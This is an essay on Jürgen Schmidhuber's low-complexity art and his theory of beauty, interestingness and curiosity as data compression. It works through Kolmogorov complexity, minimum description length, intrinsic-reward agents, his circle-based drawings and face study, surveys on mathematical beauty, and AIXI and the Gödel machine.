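# Schmidhuber's low-complexity art and his theory of beauty and curiosity as data compression

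## Before 1997: description length, formulas for beauty and curious machines

Jürgen Schmidhuber is a computer scientist who has worked on neural networks at the Technical University of Munich and at IDSIA, an artificial intelligence institute in Lugano, Switzerland. He holds that beauty and curiosity can both be explained by data compression. In his theory, the most beautiful of the patterns that an observer treats as the same kind, such as acceptable pictures of a face, is the one with the shortest description for that observer. It stays interesting only while the observer is still learning to shorten the description. *Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) extends the claim to music, jokes and physics.

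### The length of a description

The description length, or code length, of some data is the number of bits needed to specify the data to a given decoder. The length depends on what the decoder already knows. For example, the phrase "the Sicilian Defence" specifies a chess position only to someone who knows chess openings.

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each had the idea of using a universal computer, a machine that can run any program, as the decoder. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x on that machine and then stops. A string that repeats "ab" a million times has a small K, because the program needs only the two letters, a loop and the number of repeats. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer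 than 2ⁿ⁻⁹ programs of at most n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more.

The value of K depends on the computer, but only up to a constant. Any program for machine B also runs on machine A if an interpreter for B is put in front of it. K on A therefore exceeds K on B by at most the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x, and the same argument holds with A and B swapped. Mathematicians call this the invariance theorem. An interpreter of a few thousand bits hardly matters for a file of a billion bits. But for a drawing that a program specifies in a few hundred bits, the constant may exceed the whole value of K, and a language with a built-in command for circles will favour round drawings over square ones. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which of two small drawings is simpler. This is less of a problem for Schmidhuber than for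 someone who wants an objective measure, because he treats the observer as the decoder, but someone then has to specify the observer's code.

A worse difficulty is that no program can compute K. Running all programs, shortest first, until one prints x doesn't work, because some programs never stop and no general test can identify them beforehand. A proof by contradiction rules out every other method too. Suppose a program of m bits could compute K. It could be built into a loop that goes through all strings in order of length and prints the first one whose complexity exceeds n. The new program would take m bits, a few more for the loop, and roughly log₂ n bits for the number n. For large n that total is far below n, yet the program would print a string that no program of n bits or fewer can print.

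K(x) can only be approximated from above. Any program that prints x proves that K(x) is no larger than the program's length. A longer search may find a shorter program, but in general the searcher can't tell whether one exists. In *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) concedes that the approximation will be crude for most practical predictors. In his view, this means only that a limited observer will miss some patterns.

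The usual practical substitute is the principle of minimum description length. *A Probabilistic Approach to Lexical Semantic Knowledge Acquisition and Structural Disambiguation* credits it to Jorma Rissanen in 1978 and lists related proposals by Solomonoff and by Wallace and Boulton from the 1960s. Instead of searching all programs, one fixes a family of models and picks the model that minimises

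L(model) + L(data, given the model),

where L stands for length in bits. The first term keeps a model from winning by simply memorising the data. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* works through a small case with nine candidate codes: it takes log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, to name the best one, and the data then follow in that code. With an endless list of candidates one can name number k in 2 log₂ k + 1 bits, so the first candidate costs one bit and the thousandth about 21. Somebody has to choose the order of the list, and for small data the choice weighs heavily. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) shows that there are universal codes of this two-part type, which no other two-part code beats by more than a constant whatever the data. This is the invariance theorem over again, with the same weakness where data are few.

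The model may just as well be a predictor. By a standard result, which *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) restates, any probability distribution Q yields a code that spends −log₂ Q(x) bits on x, and this is optimal to within one bit. An event to which the predictor gives probability p therefore costs −log₂ p bits: one bit at p = 0.5, about 0.152 bits at 0.9 and 3.322 bits at 0.1. Take 1,000 binary symbols and a predictor that names each next symbol with 90% confidence and turns out to be right 900 times. The cost is

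900 × 0.152 + 100 × 3.322 ≈ 137 + 332 = 469 bits

instead of 1,000. (The fractions do no harm, because the encoder can round once for the whole sequence.) Overconfidence is expensive. Had the predictor named the same symbols with 99% confidence, the bill would have come to 677 bits. One also has to add the length of the predictor itself, unless the receiver already has it, and a predictor that takes 600 bits to write down would leave the sender worse off than with the raw symbols.

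Schmidhuber also mentions a simpler scheme that keeps the predictor and stores only its mistakes and their positions. This works well when mistakes are rare. Here it would require storing 100 positions at about ten bits each, which would cancel the whole saving.

### Formulas for beauty

People tried to measure beauty long before Schmidhuber. In the 1930s, the American mathematician George David Birkhoff proposed that aesthetic measure is order divided by complexity, M = O/C, and applied the formula to polygons and vases. Psychologists had a rival account, the Wundt curve, which goes back to Wilhelm Wundt in 1874. On this curve, interest rises with complexity, peaks at a middle level and then falls.

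In the 1950s and 1960s Max Bense in Stuttgart and Abraham Moles in Strasbourg tried to rebuild aesthetics on Claude Shannon's theory of information. Shannon's measure is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, the average number of bits per sign from a source that emits sign i with probability pᵢ. Nake, who took part, recounts the attempt in *Information Aesthetics* (2012). Rul Gunzenhäuser replaced Birkhoff's complexity with H and Birkhoff's order with the redundancy 1 − H/Hmax, where Hmax is the value of H when all signs are equally likely. The ratio of order to complexity then becomes 1/H − 1/Hmax, which grows without limit as H approaches zero, so a canvas almost entirely in one colour scores higher than any other picture.

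Moles expected people to find such a canvas banal and the opposite extreme chaotic. He suggested the product O × C. With Gunzenhäuser's substitutions, this product peaks when H is half its maximum. The psychologist Hans Eysenck had already questioned Birkhoff's quotient on empirical grounds, and many experiments after his produced evidence against it.

Schmidhuber's *A Formal Theory of Creativity to Model the Creation of Art* (2012) reports that Bense even argued for an ideal ratio of 1/e, about 37%, between the expected and the unexpected. A single sign's contribution to H, −p log₂ p, is also largest when p = 1/e. Helmar Frank, who belonged to the same movement, divided this contribution by H to measure how strong an impression a sign makes on the viewer. Schmidhuber rejects any fixed ratio, arguing that what is unexpected depends on what the observer already knows.

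Nake lost faith in the programme when he tried to use it. In Toronto in the late 1960s he wrote software that optimised Gunzenhäuser's aesthetic measure, using all the measures he knew as constraints. It produced a list of colour frequencies, which infinitely many pictures share, so he needed another program to decide where on the grid the colours should go. Nake argues that this happened because H describes a source that keeps emitting messages, not an individual message. If someone takes up the tiles of a patterned floor and lays them again in random order, their frequencies and H stay the same.

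He adds a historical reason. The school's hostility to everything subjective was a reaction to the Nazi regime's use of aesthetics, and it faded as conditions changed. The technical objection seems more serious, but it does not apply to Kolmogorov complexity. K applies to a single string, and the patterned floor has a short program, which the shuffled floor almost certainly lacks.

### Machines that look for something to learn

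In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and occasionally receives a number, the reward, which measures how well it is doing but does not show what it should have done. It has to learn from these numbers which actions lead to more reward later. The reward usually comes from outside, for reaching a goal or avoiding a wall. In *Learning Algorithms for Networks with Internal and External Feedback*, Schmidhuber (1990) proposed adding an internal reward for actions "that increase the model network's knowledge about the world". Researchers now call this intrinsic reward.

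*Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* (2022) describes the 1990 system as two neural networks, a controller that produces actions and a world model that predicts what the agent will observe next. Knowledge is hard to measure, so Schmidhuber used the model's prediction error as a stand-in and made the controller's reward proportional to it. The controller therefore steers towards situations that the model predicts badly. As the model learns from them, the error and the reward shrink, and the controller moves on.

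This design assumes that learning can reduce any large error. Suppose that the agent faces a screen of white noise, on which every pixel turns black (0) or white (1) at random in each frame. The best possible prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, which gives a squared error of 0.25 however many frames the model has seen. The reward for anything the model can learn fades with time, but the screen keeps producing reward, so a controller that maximises reward ends up in front of it. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) pointed out this fault in his own design and changed it to reward improvement in the model's predictions instead of their error.

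Under the new rule, a model that starts by predicting 0.9 for each pixel can reduce its expected error from 0.41 to 0.25 by learning to predict 0.5. This gain of 0.16 per pixel comes once, and afterwards the expected reward is zero. Encoding the noise takes one bit per pixel, and learning cannot reduce that. A dark room also stops giving reward, since the model soon predicts it perfectly.

Schmidhuber uses coloured boxes to illustrate the difference between rewarding improvement and rewarding error. Every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains a white-noise generator. An agent rewarded for improvement need only learn to open the next unopened red box, while an agent rewarded for error can stay with the first blue one.

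Individual prediction errors vary widely on noisy data, so the 1991 system needed a way to tell real improvement from luck. It had an extra "confidence" network that learned how reliable the model's predictions were in each situation, and the reward was the change in this estimate after each round of learning. In the experiment, the agent moved about a world of 100 states whose responses were partly random and partly deterministic. The model's error on the deterministic part fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, which shows that directed exploration can speed up learning. Schmidhuber did not compare the new design with the old one, so the claim that improvement is a better reward than error rests on the argument about noise, which is convincing enough for pure noise.

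Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, moved the idea to worlds that are random by nature, where the thing to learn is the probabilities themselves. Their agent counts how often each action in each state leads to each next state, and its reward is the amount by which a new observation shifts the resulting estimates. One way to measure the shift is the relative entropy between the beliefs after and before the observation,

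D = Σ p_new log₂(p_new / p_old),

which gives the average number of bits per event that the new beliefs save over the old ones, provided that the new ones are right. For a binary symbol, a move from 50% to 90% confidence gives D = 0.531 bits. This is the saving per symbol in the earlier example, where 1,000 bits shrank to 469.

In later accounts, Schmidhuber singles out relative entropy, but the 1995 paper lists it as one of three measures. The paper gives results for the other two, the change in the probabilities and the change in their entropy. The larger test world had 100 states with 100 actions each. In 99 states every action had a fixed outcome, and in the other every action led to a random state. With the entropy measure, the agent found this state and kept returning to it. It needed 26 million steps to learn nearly everything there was to learn, compared with 1.6 billion for random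 exploration.

So the 1995 agent seeks out the one noisy place in its world, which the 1991 design was meant to prevent. The two results do not quite conflict, because a random state still has probabilities to estimate (10,000 in this case), and the reward for repeating an experiment shrinks as the number of repetitions grows. With the probability measure, the reward is inversely proportional to that number. Still, the protection against noise is weaker here, because the reward fades slowly and each further random outcome brings a little more. Storck and colleagues also mention a world in which curiosity slowed the collection of external reward.

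A learner that only counts frequencies also misses some regularities, as Schmidhuber shows with the number π. A short program can print any number of π's digits, so their Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. Yet as far as anyone has counted, every digit and every short run of digits appears about as often as chance would predict, and a statistical predictor that sees only a limited window of earlier digits does no better than guessing. Such a learner cannot tell π from the screen of white noise. To find the regularity, it would have to search among programs. Schmidhuber says a 1997 drawing came from a related search, in which a computer helped him look for a pleasing picture with a very short description.

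## 1997 and 1998: drawings and a face made from short rules

Many artists try to convey the "essence" of an object. In *Low-Complexity Art*, published in *Leonardo*, a journal for art, science and technology, Schmidhuber (1997) wanted to make part of that idea precise. The reasoning is roughly that if a cartoon of a butterfly takes very few bits to describe and people still see a butterfly, those bits must carry what matters for recognising one. He called the result low-complexity art and described it as the computer-age equivalent of minimal art.

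A low-complexity drawing should "look right", the algorithm that produces it should be short, and a typical observer should be able to see that it is short. Schmidhuber offers no formula for looking right, so that is a matter of judgement. The third requirement excludes pictures whose algorithm is short but doesn't look it to a typical observer, such as a grid of pixels coloured black or white by the binary digits of π.

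### Drawing with circles

Schmidhuber built his drawings from circles because a very short algorithm can draw a circle and because most people know something about circles. He gives both reasons in a passage quoted in a blog post, Isegoria's *Low-Complexity Art* (2005). Familiarity matters in his theory because a viewer who already knows circles needs fewer bits to encode a picture made of them.

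The caption to *Femme Fractale*, a drawing of a human figure that Schmidhuber included in his 2012 chapter, gives the full construction. The frame is a circle, and its leftmost point is the centre of a second circle of the same size. Each point where two circles of equal size touch or intersect is the centre of two more circles, one of the same size and one half as large. The same rule applies to the new circles. Every line in the drawing is an arc of one of these circles, and it begins and ends where circles touch or intersect.

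If the frame has radius 1 and its centre at (0, 0), the second circle has its centre at (−1, 0). The two cross at (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2), and each crossing point becomes the centre of a circle of radius 1 and another of radius ½. The four centres form two equilateral triangles with sides of length 1. Repeating the rule covers the plane with such triangles, and every corner is the centre of a circle of radius 1. These circles meet one another only at the corners, so no circle of radius 1 is centred anywhere else.

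The circles of radius ½ are first centred on the same corners. Neighbouring circles touch at the midpoints of the triangles' sides, and these points become the centres of more circles of radius ½. Lines joining the midpoints divide each triangle into four smaller ones, and the same thing happens each time the radius is halved again.

In a fixed area, halving the radius gives about four times as many circles, so naming one takes about log₂ 4 = 2 more bits. If only circles centred inside or on the frame are counted, there are 7 of radius 1, 19 of radius ½, 61 of radius ¼ and 241 of radius ⅛. Picking one takes 2.8, 4.2, 5.9 and 7.9 bits respectively.

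An arc also needs two end points. Suppose arcs may end only where circles of the same size meet. Each circle has six such points, so there are 6 × 5 = 30 possible clockwise arcs, which takes 4.9 bits. With two more bits to specify which of the four sizes the circle is, an arc takes 9.7 bits on the largest circles and 14.8 bits on the smallest. Forty arcs on the smallest circles take about 593 bits. Forty arbitrary arcs, each with five numbers of ten bits (two for the centre, one for the radius and two for the ends), would take 2,000. The rule that generates and numbers the circles adds a fixed number of bits, which depends on the programming language and could easily be as large as the total for the arcs.

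Small enough circles can trace any outline, so the rule alone does not make a drawing simple. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, reprints a picture of a butterfly and a vase with a flower from the *Leonardo* paper. He calls it simple because it uses few circles and rather large ones. It is hard to find large circles that form a recognizable picture. *Femme Fractale* took him several months and thousands of trials and sketches, using a computer to search and his own experience to guide the search.

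According to Schmidhuber, most people quickly notice that the curves of the butterfly picture somehow fit together, but few can immediately name the rule. This only loosely meets his requirement that a typical observer can see that the picture is simple, since people can feel that lines fit without seeing that a short program drew them. He adds that people who understand the algorithm tend to appreciate the drawing more. That may be true, but people who like the drawing may also be the ones who bother to learn how it works. Schmidhuber describes the support for his theory at that point as anecdotal. A simple experiment would be to redraw the butterfly with the circles shifted slightly off their proper centres and ask people which version they prefer.

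### The claim about beauty

The drawings go with Schmidhuber's general claim about beauty. In symbols, the beauty of data D for an observer O is

B(D, O) = −L(D, O),

where L(D, O) is the number of bits that O needs to encode D, given O's own way of encoding and memorising it. Among patterns that O classes as comparable, the one with the highest B is the most beautiful to O. (The 2008 paper leaves out the minus sign, but its examples make sense only with it.)

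The claim would be false if it were not restricted to comparable patterns. A blank page has a shorter description than any drawing, so it would be the most beautiful picture, much like the one-colour canvas that scores highest under Gunzenhäuser's formula. For faces, Schmidhuber answers that a realistic picture has to satisfy certain constraints on the shape and size of the features. A more compact code makes a picture more beautiful only when the pictures being compared all fall within the acceptable tolerances.

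A great deal therefore depends on the tolerances. A smiley consists of a circle, two dots and an arc, and everyone recognises it as a face. If it is comparable with a portrait, it should be more beautiful than almost any portrait. A defender of the theory can plausibly reply that people do not treat smileys and portraits as the same kind of picture. But researchers would then have to define the classes before looking at the beauty ratings. Otherwise they could call any simple but ugly face "not comparable" afterwards, and no observation could count against the claim. They could avoid this by asking one group to sort pictures into kinds and a different group to rate their beauty.

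The other qualification, that the description length is relative to this observer's encoding, separates the claim from older formulas for order and complexity. Schmidhuber gives the example of a compressor that has processed many faces, stores a prototype and encodes each new face by its deviations from it. As a rough illustration, suppose that a measurement such as the length of the nose follows a bell curve. An event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so a deviation of d standard deviations takes about 0.72d² bits more than no deviation, or 0.72 bits more at one standard deviation and 2.9 at two. Faces near the prototype therefore take fewer bits to encode and should look beautiful. Schmidhuber thinks this also explains why many people prefer faces similar to their own, since seeing themselves in the mirror every day shifts their prototype.

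Average faces are attractive, but not the most attractive. In 1998 Schmidhuber cited experiments by Perrett, May and Yoshikawa (1994) in which exaggerating certain deviations from an average face led to higher ratings. If a code stores only deviations from the prototype, the exaggerated faces need more bits, so his theory would wrongly rank them as less attractive. The theory holds only if those faces have some other regularity that saves more bits than the deviations add, and Schmidhuber looked for one in geometry.

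### A face on three grids

Schmidhuber (1998), in *Facial Beauty and Fractal Geometry*, constructed a woman's face instead of blending photographs. He began with a square and divided each side into 24 equal intervals. By joining some of the division points he obtained three grids of squares laid over one another, one turned by 45° and the other two tilted slightly to the left and right. A line that shifts sideways by three intervals while it crosses all 24 has a slope of 1/8, or an angle of about 7.1°, which matches the tilt he describes. (He writes the angles as arcsin 2⁻³ and arcsin 2⁰ = 45°. The arcsine of 1 is 90°, so he probably meant the arctangent.)

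For finer detail, Schmidhuber inserted a line halfway between two neighbouring parallel lines and repeated this where needed. The large squares fix the basic contours of the face, and the smaller ones fix the details. Circles that fit inside the squares, shifted and scaled by powers of two, round off the transitions, such as those between the sides of the face and the chin.

The resulting face is symmetrical and obeys several old rules of proportion known from Leonardo da Vinci and Albrecht Dürer, such as spacing the eyes one eye-width apart. The grids also impose more specific relations. The lower and upper edges of the left eyebrow, when extended, meet the right eyelid and the upper edge of the right eyeshadow. Some edges of the eyebrow, nostril, nose and forehead lie on the sides of one square, and other features lie on other squares of the same size.

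Schmidhuber needs a reason to think that human viewers encode faces in a similar way. He admits that "nobody really knows" what human face-encoding methods have in common. His suggestion starts from cells in the early stages of mammalian vision that respond to edges in a particular direction. Many contours of the face he drew are parallel or perpendicular to one another, so a cell tuned to one of these directions will respond to them either strongly or hardly at all. Recording that takes about one bit, whereas an intermediate response would take several. Distances between parallel lines also recur in the same ratios, so a code could reuse the description of one part of the face to describe another. This is a reasonable guess about the viewer's code, but Schmidhuber did not measure what any viewer's brain does with the picture.

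He showed the face to 14 people, ten men aged 26 to 37 and four women aged 16 to 46. All of them called it beautiful and judged it more attractive than any of the six faces in the 1994 blending study. If each person had picked a favourite from the seven faces at random, the chance of all 14 picking the new one would have been 1 in 7¹⁴, about one in 680 billion, so the agreement was not luck. But 14 people are too few to show how common the preference is, and Schmidhuber does not report how he recruited them.

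A larger sample would not have fixed the study's design. Schmidhuber mentions that he tried hundreds of other simple geometric designs with less satisfactory results. Those faces also had short descriptions, so he was choosing among simple faces by eye. Someone who made hundreds of faces by a different method and kept the best might also have beaten the six blends. If some of the rejected designs were acceptable faces with even shorter codes, they would be counterexamples to the claim. This cannot be checked, because he reports no code lengths for the rejected designs, the winning face or the six blends.

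The grids cannot replace that measurement. Halving the spacing doubles the number of lines in a given direction, so specifying one takes another bit. After enough halvings, there is a line close to every contour of every face, so a good fit is meaningful only if we know how many bits it took.

The colours are a separate problem, because Schmidhuber matched some of them to a photograph of a real person and then edited them by hand. The short algorithm specifies the defining lines but not the skin tones, and the 14 people judged the whole picture. One could isolate the effect of the geometry by keeping the colours and moving the eyes, nose and mouth slightly off the grid. One could also look for faces that people find just as attractive but that lack this geometric construction. If such faces are easy to find, simplicity is at most one of several sources of beauty.

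### Beautiful proofs

Schmidhuber's other recurring example is mathematics. He says mathematicians find a proof beautiful when it is simple, meaning they can write it briefly in their own formal language. Many mathematicians would agree. Michael Atiyah, for instance, called elegance "more or less synonymous with simplicity".

Some survey evidence supports Schmidhuber's theory. In 1990 David Wells asked 68 mathematicians to rate the beauty of 24 theorems. Euler's equation e^(iπ) = −1 and the theorem that there are infinitely many primes were among the top choices, while a long identity about partitions of numbers came last. Some respondents marked down the theorem that every prime of the form 4n + 1 is a sum of two squares in exactly one way, because it lacked a simple proof. But the top choices are also among the best-known results in mathematics. An observer can describe familiar things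 more briefly, so the result fits Schmidhuber's theory. It fits equally well with the idea that people like what they know.

Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, put the question to mathematicians more systematically. They borrowed a method from personality research, in which people rate how well each adjective on a list describes someone. A statistical procedure called factor analysis then finds groups of adjectives whose ratings rise and fall together. When mathematicians rated proofs this way, the analysis found four dimensions: aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision. Beauty and simplicity were almost entirely unrelated in their ratings.

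The study can't be dismissed as a test of the wrong kind of simplicity merely because Schmidhuber's version is subjective. The mathematicians judged simplicity for themselves, so the study comes closer to measuring simplicity for an observer than a count of pages or symbols would. He still has two replies. First, a mathematician who calls a proof simple may mean that each step is easy, which can be true of a long proof. Second, the result concerns proofs in general, whereas his claim covers only comparable patterns, such as rival proofs of the same theorem, so a short proof of a dull fact need not be more beautiful than a long proof of a deep one. The second reply seems better to me, but making it means giving up the unqualified statement that mathematicians find beauty in simple proofs.

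Inglis and Aberdein, in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, then asked a group of mathematicians to assess one proof on the same four dimensions. They disagreed widely about all of them, including the aesthetics. They had all been given the same text, so a measure of simplicity that depends only on the proof cannot explain the disagreement. Blåsjö, in *Mathematicians Versus Philosophers in Recent Work on Mathematical Beauty*, distinguishes accounts that reduce beauty to objective notions such as symmetry or simplicity from accounts that start from the mathematician's experience. The disagreement is a problem for the objective accounts. Schmidhuber's theory allows for it because different observers have different codes, but so does any theory in which taste varies. Supporting his theory in particular would require showing that the mathematicians who could encode the proof most briefly also liked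 it best.

Kinnear and Inglis (2025) address that question more directly in *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?* They had undergraduates rate the aesthetics of a proof and complete three assessments of how well they understood it. Self-reported understanding was moderately associated with higher ratings, but scores on the two performance tests had almost no association with them. This fits poorly with Schmidhuber's theory, since a student who has grasped a proof can reconstruct it from a few ideas and should need fewer bits to store it. It also casts some doubt on his remark that people who understand the circle algorithm appreciate the butterfly more. However, understanding is only a rough proxy for code length, and a comprehension test may miss the kind of understanding that lets someone compress an argument.

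## 1997 to 2012: from beauty to interest, curiosity and fun

Someone who knows a tune by heart needs very few bits to encode it. By Schmidhuber's 1997 definition, the tune is then about as beautiful to her as it will ever be, yet she may be bored with it. Ranking the tunes she knows by description length gives her no reason to look for a new one.

The curious agents of the early 1990s earned reward for improving their predictions. In *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts*, Schmidhuber (2006) connected this reward to beauty. He argued that a beautiful thing triggers curiosity reward only until the observer has absorbed the regularity that makes it simple. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, he wrote that "known beauty is boring" and called interestingness the first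 derivative of subjective beauty, meaning its rate of change over time.

### Interest as a change in beauty

The 1997 formula for beauty needs only a clock. If O(t) is the observer's state at time t, including what O knows and how O currently compresses data, the formula becomes

B(D, O(t)) = −L(D, O(t)),

where L is again the code length in bits. Schmidhuber, in *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, then defines the interestingness of D over one time step as

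I(D, O(t)) = B(D, O(t)) − B(D, O(t−1)).

This is compression progress, the number of bits that O saves by re-encoding the same data with an improved compressor. Schmidhuber also calls it surprise, aesthetic value, joy and fun. He added the minus sign in B in 2010. Without it, a listener's interest would be negative whenever she learned something.

Suppose that a listener hears a new tune five times, and her code for it shrinks as follows.

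| Hearing | Bits needed | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | none yet |
| 2 | 900 | 100 |
| 3 | 600 | 300 |
| 4 | 450 | 150 |
| 5 | 450 | 0 |

She needs 1,000 bits to encode a recording of noise at every hearing, and because that number never falls, the noise is never interesting. An old favourite always needs 100 bits, so it isn't interesting either, although by the definition it is the most beautiful of the three at every hearing. The new tune is most interesting at the third hearing. By the fifth, it is as beautiful as it will get and no longer interesting.

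The rewards add up to 550 bits, which is the difference between the first code and the last. This holds for any fixed data, because the intermediate lengths cancel:

I(D, O(1)) + … + I(D, O(T)) = L(D, O(0)) − L(D, O(T)).

The speed of learning changes when the reward comes but not the total, and no code can shrink below zero bits, so a single recording can provide only a finite amount of fun. Forgetting doesn't increase the total either, as long as losses count as negative reward. If the listener's code grows from 450 bits back to 700, she loses 250 and can only earn the same 250 again. If losses were ignored, an agent could keep getting reward from one tune by repeatedly forgetting and relearning it.

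Schmidhuber distinguishes two ways of having fun. An agent can find a better code for old data, or it can act to produce new data and then learn to compress them. The first kind of fun runs out, as the sum shows, but the second can continue as long as the world still has regularities that the agent doesn't know.

### The agent

To turn the definition into a reward for a machine, let h(≤t) be the agent's history up to time t, with all its observations, actions and rewards, and let p(t) be its compressor at that time. C(p, h) is the number of bits needed to specify the compressor p together with whatever in h deviates from its predictions. The intrinsic reward is

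r_int(t+1) = C(p(t), h(≤t+1)) − C(p(t+1), h(≤t+1)).

Both terms contain the same history, and only the compressor changes. Suppose the old compressor needs 1,000 bits for the history so far and 20 more for the latest observation, and learning then reduces the total to 990. The reward is 1,020 − 990 = 30 bits. Comparing the old compressor on the old history with the new one on the longer history would give only 10, because the 20 bits for the new observation would be subtracted from the reward. An agent rewarded this way would do best in a dark room, where new observations take almost no bits to encode. Using the average number of bits per observation wouldn't fix this, since an hour in the dark lowers the average without any learning.

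Over a lifetime in which the history keeps growing, the rewards add up to

(bits that each observation cost on arrival) − (bits that the final compressor needs for the whole history),

with the length of the starting compressor included in the first term. Noise is expensive on arrival and just as expensive at the end, so it contributes nothing. The dark room is cheap both times. An agent earns most from observations that look expensive when they arrive and later turn out to have a short description.

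The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards until it dies. External reward can be added to intrinsic reward. Schmidhuber points out that intrinsic reward fades when nothing remains to learn, while external reward continues as long as its sources do.

In the simplest version of the agent, the controller acts and observes the result, the compressor learns, and the agent tests the old and new compressors on its whole history before acting again. Each test takes longer as the history grows. After a day at ten observations a second, the agent would have to predict 864,000 observations twice, once with each compressor, before its next action.

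Schmidhuber therefore runs two processes in parallel. The controller chooses an action, observes what follows, checks whether any reward has arrived (if not, the reward is zero) and adjusts its behaviour. Meanwhile the compressor copies the history, measures how well it compresses that copy, learns from it and measures again. When it finishes, perhaps many steps later, it sends the difference to the controller as reward. It could do some of this work while the agent "sleeps".

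The delay makes it harder for the controller to learn which action earned a reward, because the agent may have taken a hundred others by the time the reward arrives. Schmidhuber suggests signalling to the controller when an evaluation begins, but he concedes that the delay may still place a heavy burden on it. The systems he had built by 2010 avoided the problem by evaluating only parts of the history, though he notes that a decline in performance on older data may then go unnoticed. An agent could move back and forth between two rooms, forgetting one while it learned the other, and collect reward each time.

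The full test also requires the agent to keep everything it has ever observed. Schmidhuber calls the data "holy" and argues that even people might have enough storage space. He assumes 10¹⁰ neurons with 10⁴ synapses each, six bits per synapse and half the brain available for raw data. That gives 3 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 100,000 bits for every second of a long life, roughly the rate of a film at reasonable resolution. The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only that there might be room. People's poor memory for most of what they have seen suggests that brains don't store all their input.

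A short code can also be too slow to use. Schmidhuber's remedy is to add the logarithm of the running time τ to the cost:

C_τ(p, h) = C(p, h) + log₂ τ(p, h).

Halving the running time then counts as much as saving one bit. A compressor that needs 500 bits and 2¹⁰ steps scores 510, a better (lower) score than the 515 of one that needs 495 bits and 2²⁰ steps. An agent using this measure also gets a reward of ten bits for making its compressor 1,024 times faster without shortening the code. This fits the pleasure people take in getting quicker at something they can already do.

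Between 1997 and 2002 Schmidhuber tried to avoid the computationally demanding tests altogether with a betting game. Two modules, the "left brain" and the "right brain", write programs in a universal programming language. One proposes a computation and bets on its outcome, for example on whether a certain memory cell will contain the number 5 when the program stops. The other can decline the bet or accept it by predicting the opposite. The machine runs the program, and the loser pays the winner. Neither module gains when they agree, so each looks for outcomes that it can predict and its opponent can't. Computation takes time that could go into other bets, which favours experiments that are quick to find and run. Schmidhuber reports that the system passed through several stages of development, both with and without external reward. But the winnings measure a module's lead over its opponent.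 Two modules that learn equally fast break even, however much they learn, so the game only loosely approximates compression progress.

### The best possible curious agent

The reward does not specify how to find the actions that earn it. Finding them is unusually hard because the reward disappears once the agent has learned what there was to learn. A controller that keeps returning to the place of its last discovery will stop earning reward there. It has to predict this decline, and ordinary reinforcement learning does not guarantee that it will.

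AIXI, designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a theoretical agent that considers every computable way the world might respond to its actions. It weights each possibility, updates the weights as observations come in, and takes the first step of the plan with the highest expected reward. Its average reward approaches that of an agent that knew the world's rules from the start, in any class of worlds where a learning agent can achieve this. (Worlds with fatal traps are an exception, because a learner may fall in before learning to avoid them.) If AIXI is given the compression reward, it becomes, in theory, what Schmidhuber calls optimally curious, relative to its compressor. That compressor must be a limited one, since the reward has to be computable.

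No computer can run AIXI, because it sums over infinitely many possible worlds. Hutter's computable variant is limited to programs up to a certain length and running time, but there are more than 10³⁰ programs of up to 100 bits, and 100 bits is very little for a program that has to act sensibly.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine starts with any ordinary learning method and searches for proofs about its own code. It rewrites part of itself only after proving that the rewrite will bring more expected reward than continuing to search. Every such change is therefore optimal, given the axioms that describe the machine, its goal and its environment. But useful changes may have no proof, or none that the machine can find in time, and until it finds a proof it is no better than the method it started with. Schmidhuber argues that if no provably useful rewrite exists, "then humans will not find one either".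 That is true of provably useful rewrites, but engineers routinely improve programs by testing changes without proof that they will help.

He admits that neither design settles the practical question of what an agent should do with a fixed number of operations per second. A universal agent can also work out whether exploring helps it get external reward, so it needs no built-in reward for learning, which is awkward for the theory of curiosity. Schmidhuber answers that built-in curiosity saves time for agents with limited computing power in a world where external rewards are rare. He grants that curiosity can sometimes harm an agent, but his answer seems right for most worlds people would want to put a robot in.

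### Music, jokes and gravity

Schmidhuber says a listener choosing her next song should pick one that is new enough to contain something she can't yet predict but familiar enough that she can learn it quickly. This rules out both the song she has just heard ten times in a row and one whose rhythm and tonality are completely unfamiliar.

He uses Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music to show how much this depends on the listener. He suggests that it is less popular than some tunes by Bach because its structure is less obvious to most people, and that those who have studied its principles tend to like it more. In the strict form of the method, the composer puts the twelve notes of the octave in a fixed order, the row, and uses it forwards, backwards, upside down, or backwards and upside down, starting on any note, which gives 48 versions. Leaving aside rhythm and octave, a listener who hears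 no pattern needs 12 × log₂ 12 ≈ 43 bits for each statement of the row, or about 2,150 bits for fifty statements. A listener who recognises every version needs 29 bits for the first statement and 5.6 for each of the others, about 300 in all.

On these figures, learning to hear the row would yield about 1,850 bits of fun. It is unclear whether many people can learn to hear it, and for those who can't, that part of the music remains noise. The theory explains how one piece can be rich for one person and tedious for another without either being wrong.

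Schmidhuber explains jokes in the same way. His example is a sentence about the "Four Big F's" that drive living things: feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. A reader who expects a fourth F-word is surprised by "mating". If she had given it a probability of one in a thousand, the word takes about ten bits to encode. She then sees that it replaces an obvious F-word, and if she can encode "polite substitute for the expected word" in three bits, she saves seven. If the sentence had ended with "Tuesday", she might have been just as surprised, but she would have found nothing to learn or laugh at.

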